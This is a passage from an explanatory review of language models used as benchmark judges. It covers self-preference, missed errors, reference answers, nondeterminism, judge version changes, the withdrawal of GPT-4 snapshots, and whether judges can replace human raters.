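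The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a model family that is not being tested. This removes direct self-preference and should reduce family preference. It offers less protection against leakage, since developers often do not disclose whose text they trained on. An unrelated judge can also have strong preferences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, for example, favoured Anthropic's models in Han and Kim's test.

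A panel with judges from several families reduces the effect of each judge's bias. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges raised the win rate of models from their own family by an average of 6.7 points. If one judge in a panel of four does this, the panel's average rises by only 1.7 points. The bonuses roughly balance if every tested family has one judge on the panel, but a model from a family without a judge is at a disadvantage. Panels in which one judge was related to one of the two tested models gave a different result from a balanced panel of four in 18.5% of comparisons.

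A balanced panel can still be inaccurate. On pairs where two human annotators agreed, the panel in this experiment matched them 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common label. Judges can also share errors, which voting does not remove. In Han and Kim's test, the majority of five judges ranked the models less accurately than the best two judges did on their own.

Rewording the answers is meant to hide the habits a judge finds familiar. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B then overrated itself by 7.2 points, down from 18.7, and the 70B version by 1.4, down from 3.3. In one of the tests by Li, Sun and colleagues, removing stylistic habits lowered the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, while changing only the wording lowered it to 11.2%.

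Paraphrasing the answers did not reduce GPT-4's self-preference in one test against human labels. The test used pairs in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer than wrongly chose the other. The difference was 17.8 points with the original answers and 18.7 after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing also changes the style of an answer, which is often part of what the user asked for in an open-ended request, so a benchmark that rewrites every cover letter no longer tests how well the models write them.

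Asking the judge to reason before its verdict has also produced mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it clearly reduced the preference for wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference with reasoning than without it.

Calibration produced the largest improvement in the test against human labels, reducing the difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points. It estimates the judge's bias from a separate set of examples and then adjusts the judge's scores. Spiliopoulou and colleagues similarly propose subtracting the estimated self-preference and family preference from a judge's grades. The correction has to match the task, because in their data GPT models favoured themselves more on logical correctness than on most other qualities, and most judges favoured themselves more on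 open-ended questions than on summaries.

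## Wrong answers and missed instructions

Human preferences show which answer people like better, not whether that answer is true or does what the user asked. People sometimes prefer a wrong answer because it is longer or better written, and a judge that favors the same qualities will also choose the wrong answer.

One instruction in the LLMBar test set asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. One answer is just "96", which is correct. The other explains in full sentences how to calculate the surface area of any cube and gives the formula 6s², but doesn't work out the number. It looks more helpful, but the method it describes in words (multiply the side by itself twice) would give the volume. The user asked for a calculation, so the bare number is the better answer.

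*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a judge first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass these checks. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" therefore ranks above "1+1=2", which is true but does not address the question.

### Polished answers to a different question

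*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which only one answer per pair follows the instruction. The researchers drew 100 "natural" pairs from existing preference collections, leaving out pairs in which the choice was a matter of taste. In one pair they left out, the instruction asked for a yes-or-no question, and the human label marked a question about lunch as better than one about a meeting.

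The researchers designed the other 319 pairs, which they call "adversarial", to mislead a judge. For most of these, they took an instruction and found a similar one that needs a different answer, or had GPT-4 write one. For example, they changed a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" to one about "bigger fish to fry". Typically, a weak model answered the original instruction and a stronger model answered the similar one, so the answer to the wrong question was the more polished of the two. For the remaining 93 pairs, GPT-4 or the researchers wrote the misleading answer directly.

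Four judges based on ChatGPT then compared each adversarial pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected mistakes. In the cube example, they changed the weak model's answer from 144 to 96.

To check that the labels were objective, two of the paper's authors judged each of 80 pairs without knowing the labels. They agreed on 75 (94%), including 57 of the 60 adversarial pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) picked the right answer, averaged over both orders, where guessing would give 50%.

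| Prompt | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| With rules | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| With rules, explanation first | 94.5% | 76.6% |
| With rules and a checklist | 93.0% | 82.0% |
| With rules and GPT-4's own answer as a reference | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| With rules, checklist and reference | 96.0% | 82.8% |

The rules in the prompt required GPT-4 to put following the instruction ahead of helpfulness and detail, and to prefer answers that contain exactly what the user asked for. They account for 7.7 of the 9.7 points between the worst and best results on adversarial pairs. This suggests that GPT-4 could often detect that an answer had missed the instruction, but did not base its verdict on this until the prompt required it. The checklist consists of up to three questions that GPT-4 writes for each instruction. If the user requests three tips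 for staying healthy, for example, one question is whether the answer gives exactly three.

Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict is standard advice, and it had slightly helped on the Vicuna questions. On the adversarial pairs, however, it lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about four points. Zeng and colleagues observed that GPT-4's written reasoning often favored the polished answer even more.

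Even with the best prompt, GPT-4 was right on 82.8% of adversarial pairs, well short of the experts. The experts' 95% on these pairs is the rate at which two of them agreed. If their mistakes were independent, each expert was right about 97% of the time, so the gap is closer to 14 points than to 12. The adversarial pairs are deliberately unusual, so GPT-4's 93.5% on natural pairs is a better guide to how it handled ordinary answers that clearly differed in quality.

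Models trained on preferences did much worse. A reward model trained on human votes picked the right answer in 70.0% of the natural pairs but only 38.0% of the adversarial ones, which is worse than guessing. It had apparently learned more about what makes an answer appealing than about whether the answer does what was asked.

For some instructions, developers can use a program instead of a judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses only instructions of this kind, such as ending an email with a particular postscript. This avoids the judge's errors, but a program cannot check whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old.

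### Errors on problems GPT-4 could solve

GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to problems that it solved correctly on its own. In Zheng and colleagues' test on ten math questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 of 20 when it was told to solve the problem first, and to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had written separately.

The problem also occurred with a logic puzzle. Oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the question is whether bananas must cost more than both. Two chatbots answered "false". GPT-4 called both answers accurate and picked the one with the clearer explanation, although it correctly answered "true" when given the puzzle alone.

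GPT-4 probably repeats these mistakes because each word it writes depends on all the text before it. When the prompt contains only the question, a correct derivation is the most probable continuation, but adding two confident wrong answers makes GPT-4 more likely to repeat their numbers and arguments. In the fruit puzzle, both chatbots had made the same mistake, so GPT-4 could not find it by comparing their answers.

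This would also explain why a separately written solution helped more than telling GPT-4 to solve the problem first, although Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### A reference has to be right

A separately written solution helps only if GPT-4 can solve the problem. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the reference solutions GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. For one question, GPT-4 had to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). It used the right formula but made a sign error, got 0 and concluded that the points lie on a line. The area is 3, so a judge that follows this reference will mark the correct answer wrong.

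The researchers corrected these references by hand and added 160 new questions on business and finance, with solutions written by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with degrees in finance or a related subject marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting any answer with a mistake as incorrect. Five of the models then judged the same answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human reference.

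The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa. Agreement is shown separately for the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly.

| Task | GPT-4o's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark one answer as correct or incorrect | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Mark one answer as correct or incorrect | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
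| Pick the correct answer of two | Right | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Pick the correct answer of two | Wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

When GPT-4o chose between two answers, using its own answer as a reference helped a lot if that answer was right. If it was wrong, agreement fell from 0.28 to 0.14, though this difference could be due to chance. With a human reference, GPT-4o judged answers almost as well on questions it could not answer as on those it could.

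This weakness is hard to see in average scores, because GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions correctly. But strong models differ mainly on the hardest questions in a benchmark, where the judge is also most likely to be wrong.

When marking single answers, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with better references agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with references written by a model (kappa 0.63 against 0.52). When choosing between two answers, GPT-4o agreed with them more (0.64 against 0.56). The paper's abstract slightly overstates Qwen's advantage by not limiting it to single answers.

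It matters little who writes the reference as long as it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues found a kappa of 0.69 with the human solution and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.50 with a solution to an unrelated question, and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong solution, so a plausible but false reference is worse than none. Developers can save money by having a model write the solutions and paying people only to check them, but judges that used their own answers as references were more lenient towards their own mistakes.

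To test whether a judge is still necessary when a correct solution is available, the researchers picked whichever answer was more similar to the human reference. This gave a kappa of 0.02 with BLEU and 0.38 with the best method for comparing meanings. The five judges ranged from 0.50 to 0.87, with Llama 3.3 70B the strongest.

Judges do not always follow the reference they get. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with different answers and found that judges often scored by what they had learned in training instead. This can be useful if the reference is wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges overrule false solutions, but it is a serious fault if the reference is right and what the judge learned is out of date, for example after a change in the law.

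### Errors that only the source reveals

A judge cannot detect some errors unless it sees the material an answer should be based on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot had retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

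On a larger set of such cases, the researchers averaged the share of faulty items that a judge flagged and the share of faultless items that it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. Three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it. Using a more capable model therefore did not make up for a missing source, even though a judge could cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

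A reference answer is a poor substitute for the source when many answers are acceptable. On news summaries, judges that saw a correct reference summary instead of the article scored 0.552, about the same as with neither. Showing the reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. The judges may have treated every difference from the reference as a mistake, even though good summaries can select different facts. A reference helped on questions with a single right answer, as it did in the study by Krumdick and colleagues.

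Bad verdicts do more damage when a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge without access to the instructions, and the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without any feedback, the share rose from 84% to 87%.

### Planted errors

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted known errors in otherwise good answers, because comparing whole answers does not show which kinds of mistake a judge overlooks. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then added errors to its own answers in 22 specified ways. For example, it changed a calculation, replaced Poland with London, ignored a requested format, or altered only the final result of a solution. The researchers reviewed every change by hand.

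The FBI collection has 2,400 altered answers. Of these, 516 contain only changes that should not affect the score, and the other 1,884 contain errors. Five widely used judges missed more than half of the errors on average. They did better when given a reference answer than when they scored a single answer without one or compared two answers.

In some cases, a judge described the error correctly in its explanation and still gave the same score as before. Someone reading the explanation would notice the problem, but it would not show up in the results of a benchmark script that extracts only the score.

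The average is hard to interpret because the errors differ so much in importance. A misspelled word in a long essay may not deserve a lower mark on a ten-point scale, but a wrong final result in a calculation does. A judge that misses half of all errors may therefore miss a larger or smaller share of the serious ones.

### Right and wrong answers from the same model

JudgeBench consists of pairs of answers, one objectively right and one wrong. Tan and colleagues took difficult questions with known solutions from existing tests and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions it answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

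The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so their style is similar and a judge cannot succeed by preferring one model's writing. The researchers also used a second model, GPT-4o mini, to remove answers that an automatic checker had rejected only because of their formatting. Otherwise a judge could have identified the "wrong" answer by its layout.

Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as failures. They found that many strong models, including GPT-4o, did "just slightly better than random guessing". GPT-4o was at a particular disadvantage because, as the researchers acknowledge, they had chosen questions it answered unreliably. This choice follows from their premise that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

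### Newer judges on the same pairs

In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues reran JudgeBench in their audit of 21 judges. The table compares some of the results with those for MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences.

| Judge | Released | JudgeBench, correct | JudgeBench, kappa | MT-Bench, agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 0.31 | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 66.4% | 0.28 | 84.1% |
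| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% | 0.49 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 0.84 | 84.9% |

GPT-4o's 66.7% in the audit does not show that it had improved since 2024, because the audit's scoring was easier. The audit took one verdict per pair, so guessing would score 50%. The original rules took a verdict in each order, so a judge that guessed each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score 0%.

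Gemini has a higher percentage than Claude but a lower kappa. With two equally common labels, Gemini's 96.4% should give a kappa of about 0.93, not 0.84. This would make sense if the percentage left out pairs on which the judge named no winner. In that case, Gemini gave no usable verdict on about 5% of the pairs and Claude on about 2%, and their scores over all 350 pairs would be roughly 92% and 94%, still far above GPT-4o's.

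GPT-4o picked the wrong answer in a third of the pairs, while the best judges of early 2026 did so in about one in 25. Most of the failures on these questions were therefore due to the limits of GPT-4o and other models of its time. The questions were selected to be hard for GPT-4o, but that cannot explain the gap, since Llama 3.3 70B did just as badly. Newer models may have improved partly because they saw the questions in training, as the source tests have been public for years.

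The rate at which verdicts changed when the answers swapped places suggests that the improvement is mostly real. Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, while GPT-4o mini changed 12.7% and 38.0%. The order had more influence when these models could not identify the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, as one would expect from judges that could work out the correct answer.

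The newer judges are better largely because they can solve these problems, and they are likely to fail in the same way as older judges on problems they can't solve. Progress was also uneven. GPT-5.4 came out at about the same time as the two leaders, but with its reasoning switched off it still got almost a fifth of the pairs wrong. Gemini did much better under the same restriction.

Newer judges can also give scores that are too high on much easier material. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and human raters grade the replies of a small chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.44 for correctness and the human raters gave 1.24, with a kappa of only 0.14. When they graded whether a reply was supported by the passages the chatbot had retrieved, the averages were almost the same (1.67 and 1.63) and kappa was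 0.40. GPT-5.4 had those passages in its prompt, but they may not have been enough to establish whether the reply was correct.

### Why MT-Bench hardly tells these judges apart

The 21 judges in the audit had kappas ranging from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, a spread more than four times as wide as on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

Noise in the human votes limits how well any judge can score on MT-Bench's close pairs. Many of the other pairs, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B, are so lopsided that almost any judge gets them right. Suppose half the comparisons are easy and every judge gets 95% of them right, while on the other half a weak judge matches 65% of the votes and an ideal judge 75%. Their overall scores would be 80% and 85%, close to the audit's range of 79% to 85%.

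Another reason is that only 20 of MT-Bench's 80 conversations are about mathematics or reasoning, and most of the others have no single right answer. A judge that is much better at finding errors has few chances to show it, and finding an error doesn't improve its agreement with human raters who missed it. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

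### Law examiners and AI judges

Answers in specialist fields can be wrong in ways that only an expert notices. Law is a useful test because experienced examiners already grade written answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examining committee expected more than 90%. When a language model graded exam answers, its results differed substantially from the committee's.

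Agreement is much higher when the correct answer is known. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used legal questions about statutes, each with an official answer. In 88.3% of cases, a judge model and human raters agreed on whether GPT-4o's answer was correct. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who relied on the official answers and the relevant legal texts rather than legal training. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.74 between the judge and the raters, compared with 0.88 between the two raters.

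When the judge and the raters disagreed, the judge was nearly always stricter. It rejected an answer that the raters accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in only 0.9%. It often rejected answers that were accurate but not specific enough. GPT-5.4 had been too lenient on university policy, so developers cannot assume that judges always err in the same direction and adjust for it.

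Experts can also disagree with each other far more than the models do. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares grades for essays from the Thai bar exam. Three examiners gave one essay 1, 7 and 8 points. Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave it 5.5, and Gemini gave it 6.

The examiner who gave 1 point explained that the essay reached an acceptable conclusion but left out the decisive legal provision, an exception for people who act in good faith. All three models also identified this omission but penalized it less, giving the essay a middling grade because the conclusion was correct and the reasoning acceptable. Their scores are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, although no examiner gave the essay a middling grade.

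## When the judge model changes or is withdrawn

A benchmark score can change because the judge gives different verdicts on the same answers. A score's repeatability is how closely the results match when someone measures again. Researchers can check it by sending the same prompt to the same judge twice, rewording the prompt without changing what it asks, or giving the same answers to a different judge. A repeatable score can still reflect position bias or other consistent errors.

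### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same verdict

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so a fixed snapshot should give the same reply to the same prompt. In practice, its replies still vary a little.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explained that the variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

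A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can slightly change the probabilities in a judge's reply. This matters when two tokens, such as the letters that stand for the two answers, are almost equally probable. If the judge writes an explanation first, one different word can also affect everything after it.

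Such changes can be rare. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) sent some of its prompts a second time. This changed 7 of GPT-5.5's 1,152 scores, 8 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 12 of Claude Opus 4.5's and none of those from the open-weight Gemma 4 26B, which ran at temperature 0. The rate of change among repeated prompts may be higher than these counts suggest, because the totals include scores for prompts that were sent only once.

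### Fifty verdicts on the same answers

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, from June 2026, tests all three levels on answers of similar quality. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o answered 29 questions in ten categories and received average grades of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1, with the answers in random order. Smaller tests used temperature 0 and a second prompt.

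| What was compared | Result |
|---|---|
| One verdict with the same judge's most common verdict, temperature 1 | 86% match |
| The same at temperature 0 | 97% match for GPT-4o mini, 92% for GPT-4.1 mini |
| A judge's most common verdicts with two prompts | Same in 15 of 20 cases |
| The two judges' most common verdicts | Same on 22 of 29 questions (76%), kappa 0.51 |

The 86% overstates how often two runs agree, because either run can depart from the most common verdict. The paper's figures for each question imply that two runs agree on at most about 82% of the questions. Verdicts were almost stable on half of the questions, but on 28% of all questions, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one.

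Some of this variation is probably position bias, because the order of the answers varied between runs and a preference for one position could change the verdict. The paper attributes the variation at temperature 0 to the servers, but if the order was random in that test too, position bias could explain part of it. The second prompt also added an instruction to think step by step, so it was more than a rewording.

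This much variation can reverse a close result. Suppose a judge's most common verdict favours model X on 53 of 100 questions and model Y on the other 47, and each single verdict has a 14% chance of differing from the usual one. Y would finish ahead in about 22% of runs. Changing the judge could alter about 24 verdicts, possibly all in favour of the same model.

Repeating each comparison reduces the effect of chance. In the study, the majority of three verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 did so 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts. A single grade from 1 to 10 was also noisy, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the difference between an 8 and a 9 could be due to chance.

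### Copies, new layouts and paraphrases

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, built a tool that makes altered copies of answers and checks how a judge grades them. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (March 2026), Dev, Sloan and colleagues used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often the four judges, on average, gave the expected score on three of the benchmarks. On HarmBench and FORTRESS, the judge decides whether a reply is harmful or helps with misuse. The layout changes affected only blank lines, spaces and indentation.

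| Change to the text | Student essays, graded 1 to 6 | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout (three tests) | 35% to 53% | 50% to 62% | 73% to 83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does, except on FORTRESS. But the judges gave the expected score to 60% of the paraphrased essays and only 38% of the unchanged ones. If the test measured only consistency, the judges should have done better on the unchanged essays, so these figures probably also reflect how well their grades matched the original labels. Each test used only about ten samples, so one answer changes a single judge's result by about ten percentage points.

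The large gap between essays and safety labels is more informative. A judge that looks reliable on yes-or-no questions may not be reliable on a six-point scale, which gives it more ways to miss the expected score. In a separate test on transcripts of AI agents, GPT-4o was right about 91% of the time.

### A new judge may be no better

Developers often replace a judge with a newer or larger model and expect better verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tested that expectation on four collections of labelled answers, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. On each of the three collections that contained answer pairs, it compared every judge with the next one in its series, for a total of 18 comparisons.

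Only two of the 18 steps from one model to the next brought a statistically significant gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. On LLMBar, the set with misleading answers, accuracy rose from 46% to 62% at that step and reached 68% with the largest Qwen3 model. On PandaLM, a collection of general instructions, accuracy was 78% with the smallest Qwen3 model and 77% with the largest. No new MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it.

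Two judges with the same accuracy can still give different verdicts. If each is right on 85% of the pairs but they make different mistakes, they can disagree on up to 30% of them. The small differences in accuracy between MiniMax releases therefore do not show that their scores are interchangeable.

Taking several votes from one judge also doesn't make it much more accurate. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs with one vote and only 48.2% with the majority of five, because it made nearly the same mistakes each time.

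In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models grade the same machine learning research proposals to see how an update changes the scores. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, although many developers expect a newer judge to be stricter. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different, specific explanation for each.

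If a developer had kept the top 30% of proposals, the update would have changed 37% of the selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of this was chance, since running the same version twice also changed the selection. The update changed 12 percentage points more than a rerun did for Qwen, 35 more for Gemma and 14 more for Mistral.

### When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4 judges

The dates in the table come from two versions of *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of withdrawn models. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) records which benchmarks used which snapshots. One of the benchmarks, m-Arena-Hard, is a translation of Arena-Hard into 23 languages.

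| Snapshot | Shutdown date | Use in benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 | Baseline of the first Arena-Hard |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 26 March 2026 | None of those listed here |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March or 23 October 2026 | Judge and baseline of AlpacaEval 2, judge of the first Arena-Hard |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 | Judge of MT-Bench, under the name "gpt-4" |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 | None of those listed here |
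| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 | Judge of the second m-Arena-Hard |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | Judge of the first m-Arena-Hard |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 | Default judge of the second Arena-Hard |

The Brazilian press report *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirmed that OpenAI switched off the older GPT-4 versions on 23 October. The remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models are due to follow in January, after three months' notice.

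OpenAI's page lists two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, the most important snapshot for these benchmarks. One entry lists 26 March, and a notice from April lists 23 October. The March date is more likely. In *Deprecation notice*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer replied to the April notice that the model was already unavailable. The same developer later listed October as the end date only for fine-tuned versions.

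MT-Bench's scripts name the judge only as "gpt-4". That name eventually referred to gpt-4-0613, but MT-Bench dates from the months when OpenAI was switching snapshots. Two MT-Bench scores with the same judge name may therefore come from different snapshots.

Much of the old data is still usable after a judge model is withdrawn. Researchers can recalculate win rates from the stored verdicts, treat ties differently, correct for answer length, or collect human votes on the stored answers. Losing a baseline model matters little, because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard include its answers. But researchers can no longer use the withdrawn judge to grade a new model's answers or test it with a different prompt. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which could let them keep using the judge.

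OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Luna, which may be a poor judge. In Han and Kim's test of five judges, Luna with its reasoning switched off matched the voters' ranking least closely. OpenAI's recommendation is for general use, so a benchmark's maintainers should test Luna before they adopt it.

### A difference that comes only from the judges

Suppose models X and Y write equally good answers. In 2024, the old judge gave X an average of 8.1 out of 10. By the time Y comes out, only the new judge is available, and it grades half a point more strictly.

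| Model | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| X | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Y | Not possible | 7.6 |

The half-point gap between X's published 8.1 and Y's new 7.6 disappears when the new judge grades X's stored answers. The gap comes from the change of judge, so it does not show that X is better.

Subtracting half a point from every old score would work here only because the new judge lowers all grades by the same amount. Suppose instead that it lowers weak answers by one point, raises strong ones by half a point and leaves middling ones alone, much as Gemma 4 did. A model whose answers all got a 7 from the old judge keeps its average of 7. A model with the same old average, but with half its answers graded 9 and half graded 5, now averages (9.5 + 4) / 2 = 6.75. The two models need different corrections, which can't be worked out from their old averages alone.

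Changing the judge can shift scores even when the baseline stays the same. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. If it favours its own answers, a neutral judge would give new models higher win rates against the same baseline, so they would look better than models scored earlier even if they were not.

### Grading the same answers with both judges

The most direct remedy is to have both judges grade the same set of answers. This can work even after the old judge has been shut down, provided the benchmark has kept the old answers and the old judge's verdicts on them, because only the new judge then has to do any grading. Researchers can then compare old models with new ones on the new judge's scale, although they can no longer place new models on the old scale.

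Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 judgments before it goes into use. The developer first checks whether the new judge still distinguishes good work from bad, and should not use it if it gives more than half of the items the same score. If the new judge's rankings differ from the old judge's by more than two runs of the same judge differ from each other, the developer has to regrade everything or keep the old judge. If only the general level of the scores has moved, a correction is enough.

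The researchers set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On 48 proposals, GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, and the two versions gave different pass-or-fail verdicts on 12.5% of them. The check indicated that a correction was needed. This small sample identified the kind of change but understated its size. On a larger set, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the verdicts differed in 33% of cases, which the correction reduced to 19%.

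Repeating a test set can also reveal changes in a judge model during a study. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve judges grade the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at a change of day and at the end, to check for unannounced changes in the models. Partway through, one provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4, so the study has that judge's grades for Portuguese essays but none for English ones.

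### Open-weight judges and archived outputs

Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it, so its developer cannot withdraw that copy or change it unnoticed. When the updated Mistral model stopped distinguishing between proposals, users could have gone back to the previous version. Researchers who run the model themselves can also use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which removes the variation that Thinking Machines described.

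An open-weight judge can agree with human raters as well as a cheap closed one does. Lushtaku and colleagues compared several judges with human votes on English requests from Chatbot Arena. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B had a kappa of 0.17 at $0.25 per thousand verdicts. Among the closed models, Gemini 3.1 Flash had the same kappa at $0.47, and GPT-5.4 nano had 0.11 at $0.36. These values are low, but the researchers' own labels on 200 requests had a kappa of only 0.2 with the votes. They did not test GPT-4 or the strongest closed models, so the comparison does not show that open-weight judges match them.

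Using an open-weight model through an online service brings back some of the uncertainty. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns that a service can send requests for the same model to different providers, which may run it at different numerical precision, and may switch between them without notice. The researchers therefore fixed the provider as well as the model, and discarded any reply from another provider.

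The prompt and the software have to stay fixed too. Lushtaku and colleagues' program, JudgeArena, runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with any chosen judge. By default, it has the judge give two scores from 0 to 10 instead of using the original prompts, so its results are not comparable with the published leaderboards. It saves each run's settings, software versions and a table of the individual verdicts so that others can repeat or reanalyse the run.

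A useful archive also includes the judge's raw replies. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which answer was better, and one pair's accuracy rose by 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But the script recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it could not read a first-round reply. Because the researchers had not saved those replies, they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from correcting the default votes.

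## Whether GPT-4 can stand in for human raters

The case for replacing human raters with GPT-4 rests on three premises:

1. Human preference is what an evaluation of open-ended answers should measure.
2. GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.
3. A rater who agrees with the others that often can replace one of them.

If all three hold, GPT-4 can do the raters' work for a small fraction of their pay. OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-4 snapshots, but the argument also applies to any later judge that agrees with human raters about as often.

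### Preferences and unnoticed errors

The first premise is plausible for a chat product, which succeeds if users like its answers. For a travel plan or a cover letter, there is no answer key that could prove users wrong.

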